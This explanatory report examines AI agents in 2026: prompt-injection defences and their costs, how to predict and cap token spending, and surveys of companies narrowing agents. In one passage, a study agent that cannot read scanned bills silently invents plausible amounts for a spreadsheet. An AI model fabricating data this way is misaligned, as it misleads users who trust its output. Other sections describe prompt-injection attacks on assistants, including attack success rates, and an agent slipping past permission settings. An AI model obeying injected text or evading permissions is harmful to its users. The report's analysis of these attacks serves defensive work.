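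Their own system tracks such cases, and they used a computer to check the proof that it does. On the banking tasks, an agent built with this system, whose rules were always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did with its rules off. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. This is the best evidence so far that strict checking needn't halve an agent's usefulness, although it comes from one set of tasks. The proof shows that the system keeps data apart according to its labels and rules, but a developer still has to choose rules that cover every harmful action.

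### What OpenAI and Britain's cybersecurity agency expect

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. OpenAI sells a browser agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger. It also advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when they could, and to avoid requests as broad as telling it to review their email and do whatever was needed. This advice amounts to asking users to narrow the agent themselves.

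OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) put more emphasis on limiting the damage an attack can do. The most effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks con artists use on employees. Filters usually miss these attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Companies know that some customers will deceive their support staff, so they limit the refunds that staff can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard. When it detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either asks the user or blocks the transfer. OpenAI still expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says that relying on this won't always be feasible or affordable.

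Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has grown more pessimistic about prompt injection. Two years before its latest warning, it had said that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison was dangerous because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix.

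David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that a model reading text from someone should have only that person's permissions. Under this rule, Nadia's assistant could do no more than a stranger could while it was reading that stranger's email. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. In May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk work, so the NCSC still seems cautious.

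### How close a protected agent comes to a workflow

CaMeL fixes an agent's steps before the run begins, as a workflow does, but a model writes a new plan for every request. Nadia can therefore ask for combinations of steps that no developer thought of. This works well for much office work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected an email and calendar assistant to lose little by planning first, because other people's messages should seldom decide which steps it takes.

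It works much less well for the agent investigating the shop's failed purchases, because which file it should open depends on what the error log contains. The model could write a branch for each error it can predict, but the branches would multiply, as they do when a developer writes a workflow. If the planning model read the log and wrote a new plan, the agent could again adapt to what it finds. But the log may contain text that a customer typed into a form, and that text would then reach the model that controls the tools.

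Some defences restrict the agent less. Progent derives limits on tool calls from the user's request and can update them during a run. ROPE, which some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* designed, allows a sensitive value such as a payee only if it traces back to the user. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, each lowered task success by at most seven points, while CaMeL lowered it more than any other defence on four of the five models. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who accepts some risk can therefore keep more of the agent's usefulness, and a stronger underlying model should reduce that risk.

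An agent that doesn't need all three of Meta's properties can avoid most of this trade-off. A research agent without private data can follow any lead it finds, and a coding agent can work freely on a company's own code if it reads nothing from outsiders. The choice between safety and autonomy is hardest for assistants like Nadia's, which are useful because they read strangers' messages, have access to private data and act on both.

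The answer also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by whether the user had specified the action and its details. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action itself to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. One of the open requests asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. For such requests, Progent often allows only tools that read, so the agent can look at the list but can't carry out any task that changes something. A looser defence would have to guess which items the user had written, because the user has told the agent to follow instructions on a web page.

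## Can the cost of an agent be predicted and capped?

A developer can estimate a workflow's cost by multiplying the number of model calls by the tokens per call and the price per token. An agent's cost is much harder to estimate because its later steps cost more than its early ones and nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take.

### Why later steps cost more

At every step, the program sends the model the whole context again. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and request come to c tokens, and each step adds a tokens of tool calls and results. The first call reads c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a, and so on. Over n steps, the model reads a total of

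nc + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. If c is 10,000 and a is 2,000, ten steps read 190,000 tokens and fifty steps read 2.95 million, so five times the steps take more than 15 times the tokens.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this on 500 real software problems, which they gave to a coding agent running each of eight models. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code, mainly because it kept rereading its own history. At the software company JetBrains, the median call to a coding agent sends about 400 times as many tokens as it gets back, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*

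Model providers lower the cost by caching. They store their processing of text the model has already read, and charge less when the next call repeats that text. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed these rates per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 for ordinary input, $5 for writing input to the cache, $0.20 for reading it back, and $20 for output. At those rates, the input in the example would cost:

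| Steps | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching | Cached cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.76 | $0.17 | 1.7 cents |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $11.80 | $1.11 | 2.2 cents |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $167.20 | $10.32 | 5.2 cents |

The cached figures assume that the program writes each token to the cache once and reads it back at every later step. Caching keeps the cost per step nearly level up to about 50 steps. In a 200-step run, the context gets so long that rereading it makes up 80% of the input cost, even at a twentieth of the normal price.

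Output is a smaller part of the total but an expensive one. If 500 of the tokens added at each step are the model's own writing, they cost one cent per step, or $0.50 over 50 steps. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that output made up only 2.7% of the tokens used by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but 51% of the cost, because the cache supplied 96% of the input. Bai and colleagues found that cached reading cost more than output on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers should therefore check their own bills before deciding what to cut. Shortening the context can also raise the bill. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to reread the missing material.

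Waiting can be expensive too, because Anthropic's standard cache lasts only five minutes. If the 50-step run pauses for a person's approval just before its last call, and the person takes ten minutes to answer, the program must write about 108,000 tokens to the cache again. This costs $0.54, about half as much as all the input in the run. An hour-long cache would outlast the wait, but it costs $8 per million tokens to write.

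A developer can slow the growth by dividing the work into separate runs. Five runs of ten steps read 950,000 tokens, about a third of what one run of 50 steps reads, but each run starts without the information gathered in earlier runs unless the program passes on a summary. A workflow limits the growth further because each call reads only what the developer chose to send it. Fifty calls of 10,000 tokens read 500,000 tokens, a total the developer knows before the first call.

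### How much two runs of the same task differ

The formula gives a cost only when n is known, and n depends on what the agent finds. The agent that investigates the shop's failed purchases might trace them to the pricing code in 10 steps. If it suspected the payment company first, it might need 50 steps, and its input would cost $1.11 instead of $0.17.

Bai and colleagues ran every problem four times with each model. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Smékal used fewer tasks and more repeats, with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. When he repeated a task with the same description and settings, about two-thirds of the runs cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount.

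These results are broadly consistent. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.34 implies that the most expensive of four runs will cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues measured. The thirtyfold difference is a rare extreme among thousands of runs, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary run, though it matters for anyone who leaves an agent unattended.

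The variation also makes savings hard to detect. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ten runs on tidy code with ten on messy code for each of 27 tasks, and warns that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise. A slightly smaller bill the day after a developer rewrites a prompt is therefore very weak evidence that the new prompt saved money.

The cost of a new task is harder to predict than the cost of a repeated one. Bai and colleagues used problems that experts had rated by how long a programmer would need. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. Bai and colleagues also let each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use. The estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model tended to underestimate.

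Smékal predicted costs more accurately after paying for a trial run. When he predicted the cost of one task from the other four, the typical error was 161%. A single trial costing 11 cents reduced it to 36%, and ten trials reduced it to 25%. After one trial, a budget of 1.9 times the predicted cost would have covered 90% of the combinations of task description and reasoning effort he tested. Trial runs work well for a job that a company repeats every week, but they do little for a one-off fault, because a successful trial has already fixed it. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the study contains few runs in which the agent was badly stuck.

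Developers have more control over an agent's average cost than over how much the cost varies between runs. Replacing a full task description with a short account of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost from 12 cents to 56 cents. But no version of the description made the cost of repeated runs more consistent.

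More expensive runs are not usually better. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents reopened and edited the same files more often. Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved; for Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens. An agent that has far exceeded its usual cost may well be stuck.

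A large number of runs is easier to budget for than a single run. If 1,000 independent runs vary by Smékal's factor, their total cost will usually be within about 2% of what the company expects. But the company has to know how many runs its employees will start and for what kind of work, and in 2026 several large companies found that they did not know this.

### The bills of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. The company had encouraged their use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by AI use. Willison (2026), in *3rd June 2026*, found the overspending unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. If he is right, Uber mainly underestimated how much its engineers would use the agents, and a better estimate of the cost per run would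 not have helped much.

Uber then gave each employee a separate limit of $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison, who called the cap a rational response, calculated that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median US Uber engineer's $330,000 in pay and benefits.

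Changes in billing exposed other companies to the same problem. GitHub announced that from June 1, 2026, it would charge by tokens for all plans of Copilot, its coding assistant. Each plan would have a monthly allowance, and customers on paid plans could buy more. GitHub had previously counted "premium requests", regardless of how much text an agent reread to complete each one.

The bank Citi withdrew staff access to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on June 24, after a move to usage-based billing that month. *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the internal material behind this account, which the technology news site 404 Media obtained. In an email, the bank called those models "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption" and recommended cheaper ones for simple questions and for writing code. 404 Media's *Companies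 Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes similar restrictions across several industries, and at least one case in which AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been "doubling, almost every other month". She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month (O'Brien 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*). Six doublings in a year would multiply that by 64. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin 2026) points out that such costs have risen despite lower prices per token because agents call the model so many more times.

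Some caps are generous. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026) reported in November that Apple had cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200. Over 21 working days, the lower allowance comes to $4,200, nearly three times what Uber allows for one tool.

None of these measures replaced an agent with a workflow. Uber engineers can still let Claude Code choose every step until the budget runs out, and 95% of them use such tools, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. Citi changed which models its staff could use. Hale (2026) reported in *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* that the financial technology company Revolut dropped Claude for coding and moved to models it runs itself. A cap may still reduce autonomy indirectly, since an engineer with $50 left for the month will probably hesitate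 to leave an agent working overnight. But these companies have not given up on agents, because using agents less is different from giving them less freedom.

### Agents compared with paid labour

A large bill may still be good value if the work would have cost more to do by hand. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent setups with three qualified freelancers hired for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

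However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Someone would have to check that spreadsheet against the bills, and the $2.39 doesn't include the cost of their time.

The cost of checking can be added with a little algebra. Let H be what a person charges for the task, C the cost of an agent's run, V the cost of checking the result, and q the share of results that pass. If a person redoes the ones that fail, the average cost of using the agent is C + V + (1 − q)H. This is less than H when

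C + V < q × H

With Claude Sonnet 4 and an assumed pass rate of 50%, the right-hand side is about $12.40, so the agent saves money only if checking costs less than about $10, or 40% of what the person charged to do the whole task. At a pass rate of 90%, that limit rises to almost $20. Switching to the run that costs $0.94 would raise either limit by only $1.45. For work at these prices, the pass rate and the cost of checking matter much more than the price of tokens.

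The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that the person's own work needs no checking. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that checking can be slow. People who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than people who worked without it, partly because they had to check and debug the results, while those who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster. But only about a quarter of the 48 human recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task, so the slowdown is based on about three recordings.

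The quality results are also out of date, because the models in that study are much weaker than current ones. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The newer model is also cheaper per token. Most of the projects still fall short, but a company could save money if it can recognise the failures quickly.

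In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) and Joe Mohen use such savings to argue against rationing tokens. They say companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of deciding how many tokens each employee should get. An agency had quoted one of their portfolio companies $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one finished it in three days with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. The comparison leaves out nine days of staff time, but even at $1,000 a day the website would have cost less than $10,000. Still, this is a single success, and the people who picked it were arguing for more spending.

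They estimate that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month, so ordinary employees hardly affect the bill. They also cite the consulting firm Accenture, which found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows produced the vast majority of the cost in nearly every deployment it examined. A uniform cap therefore mostly restricts a few heavy users, who may be the company's most productive people or its most wasteful.

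Agarwal and colleagues compared the tokens used by 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks with their commits (saved changes to the company's code). When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was between 39 and 240 times the 10th percentile. This supports a complaint by Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, quoted in Fortune, that the trade "becomes harder to justify" without a direct link to useful features.

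Even a weak connection can be enough to justify spending on tokens. An Uber engineer on the median US package costs about $27,500 a month, and 10% of that is $2,750. If doubling a $1,500 budget produced 10% more useful work, the extra $1,500 would be well spent. Whether it would is very uncertain, because a busy week may lead to both more commits and more use of agents, and the two companies' engineers may work differently. Commits also miss much of what agents do, so a manager who divided tokens by commits would count that other work as waste. In a separate survey at JetBrains, 89% of technical employees' evaluations of an agent mentioned using it that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning.

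### Limits on a single run

A monthly allowance protects the company's budget but does little to stop a single run that goes wrong overnight. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, August 2026) reported on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. In 21% of them, the only control was monitoring after the fact, such as logs, which can't stop an agent's spending as it happens. Another 30% relied on caps built into their agent platform, and 25% had built a gateway, a program that every model call passes through and that can block the next one. A quarter sent work to cheaper models, which lowers the cost of a loop but doesn't end it.

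With only 107 companies, the true share without real-time control could be between about 13% and 29%, even if the sample were random. Company size made little difference, since 18% of companies with at least 10,000 employees had only after-the-fact controls, compared with 23% of smaller ones.

A cap on the cost of a run is simple to build. The program running the agent adds up the cost after each reply and stops making calls once the total reaches the limit. The program has to do the counting because models estimate their own token use poorly. If the agent creates subagents, a single limit has to cover all of them together. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so a separate limit of $5 on each one could still allow a bill of $5,000.

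Limiting the number of steps is a less reliable way to control cost. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF contains about 125,000 tokens. If an agent opened one at the first of 50 steps, the paper would stay in the context for the other 49 and add $1.83 to the cost of cached input, more than the $1.11 for everything else, without changing the number of steps. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has a setting that limits how much text it returns, which prevents this unexpected cost.

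Smékal's results suggest that a cap at twice the usual cost of a run would be reasonable. If the costs of repeated runs vary by a factor of 1.34, that cap would interrupt fewer than one normal run in a hundred. Real costs include more extreme cases than this calculation allows for, but those are often runs in which the agent keeps reopening the same files. A cap would have ended the $12 search loops that drove away Gumloop's early users, for example. It also limits the company's total spending, because 1,000 runs capped at $4 each can't cost much more than $4,000.

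The company still pays for a run that it stops, and may get nothing for it. An agent that reaches its spending limit halfway through moving customer records could leave them in two places. It is safer for the program to save the agent's progress at the limit and ask a person whether to continue, as long as that person checks what the agent has been doing before approving more money.

### Cheaper models and the cost of an accepted result

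Companies can also lower costs by routing, which means using software to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Wang at Bain said many companies use Claude Opus for everything, "including generating emails". For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges a fortieth as much for Haiku 5.5 as for Opus 5.5, for both input and output. PYMNTS reports that AT&T cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 56% through routing.

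Routing works best when the software can tell in advance which requests are easy. This is simple when sorting support tickets but much harder when fixing faults, where even experts' estimates of difficulty only weakly predicted token use. A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheap task, because some models use far more tokens than others. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. Cheaper models may also be easier to manipulate, as Gray Swan's results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggested, so a router that sends strangers' emails to the cheapest model may save a few cents but weaken security.

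A workflow with fixed steps can still be expensive. One of Parcha's could make more than a thousand model calls for a single business. A thousand calls of 10,000 tokens each would cost $40 for input on Opus 5.5 without caching, or $1 on Haiku 5.5. But the developer could work out the cost before running the workflow, and could test each type of call separately on the cheaper model.

To compare models or designs fairly, a company can divide everything it spends by the number of results it accepts. If it throws away failures and tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of passing, the cost per accepted result is

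(C + V) / q

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per run and passes 60% of the time, while a strong one costs $1.60 and passes 80% of the time. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each result, as with a written report, the cheap model costs $8.50 per accepted result and the strong one $8.25. If automated tests do the checking for almost nothing, as with well-tested code, the costs are $0.17 and $2.00. But if the cheap model keeps failing on the same tasks, retrying wastes money, and the company would do better to send those tasks to the strong model after the first failure.

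## How many developers have gone back to narrower tools?

Parcha, Gumloop and Salesforce each took back some of the choices they had given to a model, but three companies are too few to show how common this is. Surveys and forecasts put the share of companies that cancel, demote or shut down agents at 40% or even 74%. Few of those figures measure reversion, in which a team that has already built or used an autonomous agent replaces it with a workflow or a narrower tool.

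### What counts as a reversion

Three other decisions can look to outsiders like a return to narrower tools. A team may build a narrow tool from the start, so it never had an autonomous agent to replace. It may cancel an agent project without starting another. Or it may keep its agent but stop using the software framework, the ready-made code it built the agent on.

Octomind, which uses agents to write and repair automated software tests, dropped the LangChain framework in 2024 to build more ambitious agents. According to *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, the company had adopted LangChain in early 2023 and used it in production for over a year. Its engineers wanted to move from a single agent to one that could create subagents, or to several specialists working together. They also wanted to change an agent's available tools during a run. LangChain got in the way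 of both, so they wrote their own code. Octomind nevertheless advised other developers to keep things simple while the technology settled.

Developers commonly build narrow tools from the start. *Building effective agents* recommended this in 2024, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) still presents that guide's approach. A developer who follows this advice and stops at a workflow has started with a narrow tool rather than gone back to one.

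Most companies never had a fully autonomous agent to replace. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already done so, but only 15% were considering one that worked without human oversight.

A survey of 603 business and technology leaders that July had similar results. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey, and both would presumably have preferred results that showed more trust.

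### How developers build the agents they put to use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot with real users. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents, which drew 306 valid responses. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described a system explicitly in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

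Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows. One team's system helps medical staff get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works by itself within each stage, but it can't change the order or add a stage. It has more freedom than the model in Google's refund workflow, but much less than an autonomous agent. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent moves code to newer versions of a data-processing system and works in a sandbox where automated tests check the result.

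In the survey, 60 teams reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. Even if the sample were random, the true share at ten or fewer could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%, because so few teams answered.

An agent that takes few steps may still choose them itself rather than follow a path fixed in code. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code took about ten actions per instruction on average and chose most of them itself. The survey result is therefore better evidence that people checked on these systems often than that the systems followed fixed paths. The interviews support the claim about fixed paths, but they cover only 20 teams.

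Pan and colleagues also report that 83% of practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or human labour preferred the agent. This is only weak evidence against a retreat to narrower tools, because very few teams made the comparison. The reported share, 38.7%, fits 12 teams out of 31, and 83% would then mean ten of the 12. The sample is also biased toward agents, because a team that preferred ordinary software after comparing the two would probably have had no deployed agent to report.

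Those teams may not have preferred autonomy, either. The study counts a model working through a fixed sequence as an agent, so a team could prefer its "agent" to the old software even if it had chosen every step in advance. Gumloop could have given the same answer after it abandoned Auto-GPT for its pipelines.

### Why those teams kept their agents short

Reliability was the main difficulty. When 29 teams ranked five kinds of challenge, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, speed and the ability to serve more users. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and governance first.

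The ranking had no separate category for security, so it provides little direct evidence about it. In the interviews, teams said they prioritized correctness and handled security mostly by restricting what their agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, three used sandboxes or simulated environments, one put a layer of restricted tools between the agent and live systems, and one matched the agent's permissions to the user's. The last team found that its agent could still get around the permissions when documents and tools had conflicting settings.

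Just over half of the deployed systems in the survey mainly served the company's own employees. Employees are less likely than strangers to plant malicious instructions, so these teams may have put off dealing with much of the prompt injection problem. They couldn't ignore it, because 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data and an employee's agent may still read a stranger's email.

Cost seems to have mattered little in 2025. The interviewed teams considered the price of running a model negligible compared with the wages of the doctors and engineers whose time it saved. The interviews took place before the bills that led Uber and Citi to restrict their staff's use of AI in 2026, so a later study might find something different.

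Pan and colleagues describe the limited autonomy as deliberate. They also compare the deployed systems with their full survey, which adds prototypes, research systems and retired systems, and which allowed more steps before a person intervened. This could mean that teams start with an autonomous agent and narrow it before release, which would be a form of going back to narrower tools. But the comparison is between different systems at one time, so the same pattern would appear if the ambitious prototypes never reached users, or if research teams had different goals.

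In *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (December 2025), Drew Breunig chose the first explanation, arguing that developers "compromise and build simpler agents" to make them reliable enough to release. That is plausible and fits Parcha's experience, but the survey didn't follow any team through such a compromise. He also describes the survey as covering more than 300 teams with agents in production, but the researchers could confirm this for only 86 systems, some of them pilots.

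Breunig adds evidence from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its analysis of about 100 trillion tokens found that prompts and sequences of exchanges kept getting longer in programming but not in other kinds of work. If many developers outside programming had been abandoning long-running agents, their sequences should have become shorter. They stayed about the same length, which suggests that these developers had made little use of such agents in the first place.

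The sample has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found their participants through professional networks, a university course and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They chose systems that had reached users, which left out most of the failures, including any agent a team had already replaced. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The best models their interviewees used were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that most agents in regular business use in 2025 were narrow, whether or not their developers had tried broader ones first.

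### Twelve companies that could not check enough

A smaller study explains why capable agents may stay out of everyday use. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they used AI in software development. The lead researcher works at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The team placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced practice it had in production:

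| Level | What it involves | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use tools that the company hasn't provided | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants, with some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle particular tasks within set bounds | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents divide up work, with people coordinating them | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
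| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the 12 were also experimenting with more advanced systems than they used in production. One company, whose products have to meet safety regulations, had a group of agents that examined possible malfunctions, judged how severe each would be and wrote a table of requirements. A person reviewed only the final result. The company couldn't use the system for real safety work because the rules required it to document the limits of the system's behaviour, and nobody could state those limits for a model that may answer differently each time.

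Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute the gap between experiment and production to two problems. First, an agent often lacks information that a developer on the project would have, because the information is confidential, scattered across departments or written in a language that only one company uses. Second, somebody has to check the agent's work even when it is well informed. Compilers and tests catch some faults in code, but they can't establish that the code does what the company wanted, so a person makes the final judgement. Reviewers therefore have more to read as agents write more code. One of the safety-regulated companies already required two people for each code review.

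Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the agent's version line by line. Agents worked better on bounded tasks with results that people could inspect. At another company, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

These companies had not gone back to narrower tools. They were testing agents that did more than the ones they had in production, so they were still deciding whether to move forward. The study can't show how common such caution is among software companies in general, because the researchers recruited through their own networks, seven of the 12 companies had more than 1,000 employees, and for four of those seven the researchers relied on one person's account.

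The explanation helps account for the success of coding agents elsewhere. Blahunka's agents could test each feature of his note-taking app, and he knew what he wanted the app to do. A car manufacturer's requirements, by contrast, may be spread over thousands of documents, with no test that covers every requirement.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in a month

VentureBeat's monthly surveys of its readers and panel members show the clearest sign of growing caution in 2026. Among companies that use autonomous agents, 75% said in July that they let agents put changes into production based on automated checks, without human review, or were working to allow this within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Over the same period, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future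 rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, and about 16% of their companies had no autonomous agents. That leaves roughly 118 respondents. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true figure between about 47% and 65%. If July's sample was similar in size, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But each month's survey had different respondents, who had chosen to take part. In August, 53% of them made the final decisions about buying AI, compared with 44% in July. Plumb checked whether this explained the result and found an even larger fall among the final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups may remain. Use of OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. It is unlikely that so many companies adopted the same product in one month, and more likely that the August survey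 reached a different mix of companies.

The July figure may also have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times reported that in an earlier wave of the survey, with 157 companies, about two-thirds allowed such changes or were working towards them. If that figure includes companies without autonomous agents, it should be compared with 47% in August, so there may still have been a real decline over the summer. Three survey waves with changing groups of volunteers are too few to establish a trend.

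Even after the fall, a majority still wanted to let agents make some changes without review. Only 32% already allowed it, for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the majority also includes the 24% that were still building towards it. A company that abandons such a plan keeps its existing human review.

Whatever its cause, the drop does not measure how many developers went back to narrower tools, because a company can require approval for every change and still let the agent decide how to find a fault and write the repair. Companies also had good reason to be more cautious. Of the respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or another feature based on a language model had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers.

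The consulting firm KPMG has recorded similar tightening over a longer period. In the third quarter of 2025, more than three in five of the leaders it surveyed were adding human oversight because they didn't trust their agents enough, up from 45% a quarter earlier, according to CIO Dive. The share limiting agents' access to sensitive data rose from 45% to 63%. A year later, KPMG found that 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI must not decide by itself, and 43% enforced budgets for tokens or computing. Over the same quarter, the share building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%. Companies seem to have been adding agents and restrictions at the same time, much as supporters of fixed limits recommend.

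KPMG's surveys also show that a single drop can be misleading. *AI at Scale* (2026) reported that the share of companies deploying agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, after rising from 11% at the start of the year. KPMG argued that the leaders among them were "not pulling back" and had adopted stricter definitions of an agent. KPMG earns money from helping companies adopt AI, so it had a motive to play down the drop. But its release for the next quarter, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), described broad deployment. A real collapse would be unlikely to reverse so soon, but a change in what people call an agent could easily produce such a swing.

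### Cancelled projects and agents taken offline

The most widely quoted number about failed agents is a forecast. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. The announcement also includes a poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, which makes the forecast look better supported than it is. In the poll, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agents and 42% said they had invested conservatively, but Gartner didn't ask about cancellations.

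Gartner analyst Anushree Verma called most of the projects early experiments driven by hype, and said that many didn't need an agent at all. If she was right, some companies will presumably replace a cancelled project with a simpler tool, while others will buy a finished agent from a vendor or drop the idea. All three count as cancellations in the forecast. Despite the cancellations it expected, Gartner predicted in the same announcement that a third of business software would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024.

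A second forecast comes closer to reversion. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents after incidents in production exposed gaps in their controls. Gartner divides agents into four levels:

1. Agents that observe can only read data and report to the user.
2. Agents that advise can also draft or recommend actions, which people carry out.
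3. Agents that act with approval need a person to confirm every action.
4. Agents that act autonomously work within set limits, and people review the exceptions and logs.

A company that demotes an agent from level 4 to level 3 removes its autonomy, but the model may still choose the steps. Demoting it to level 2 would take away its power to act and make it a narrower tool. The forecast combines both kinds of demotion with agents that companies switch off entirely. It also counts enterprises, not agents, so a bank that demotes one of its 50 agents would presumably count as much as one that demotes them all. The announcement gives no data to support the 40% figure.

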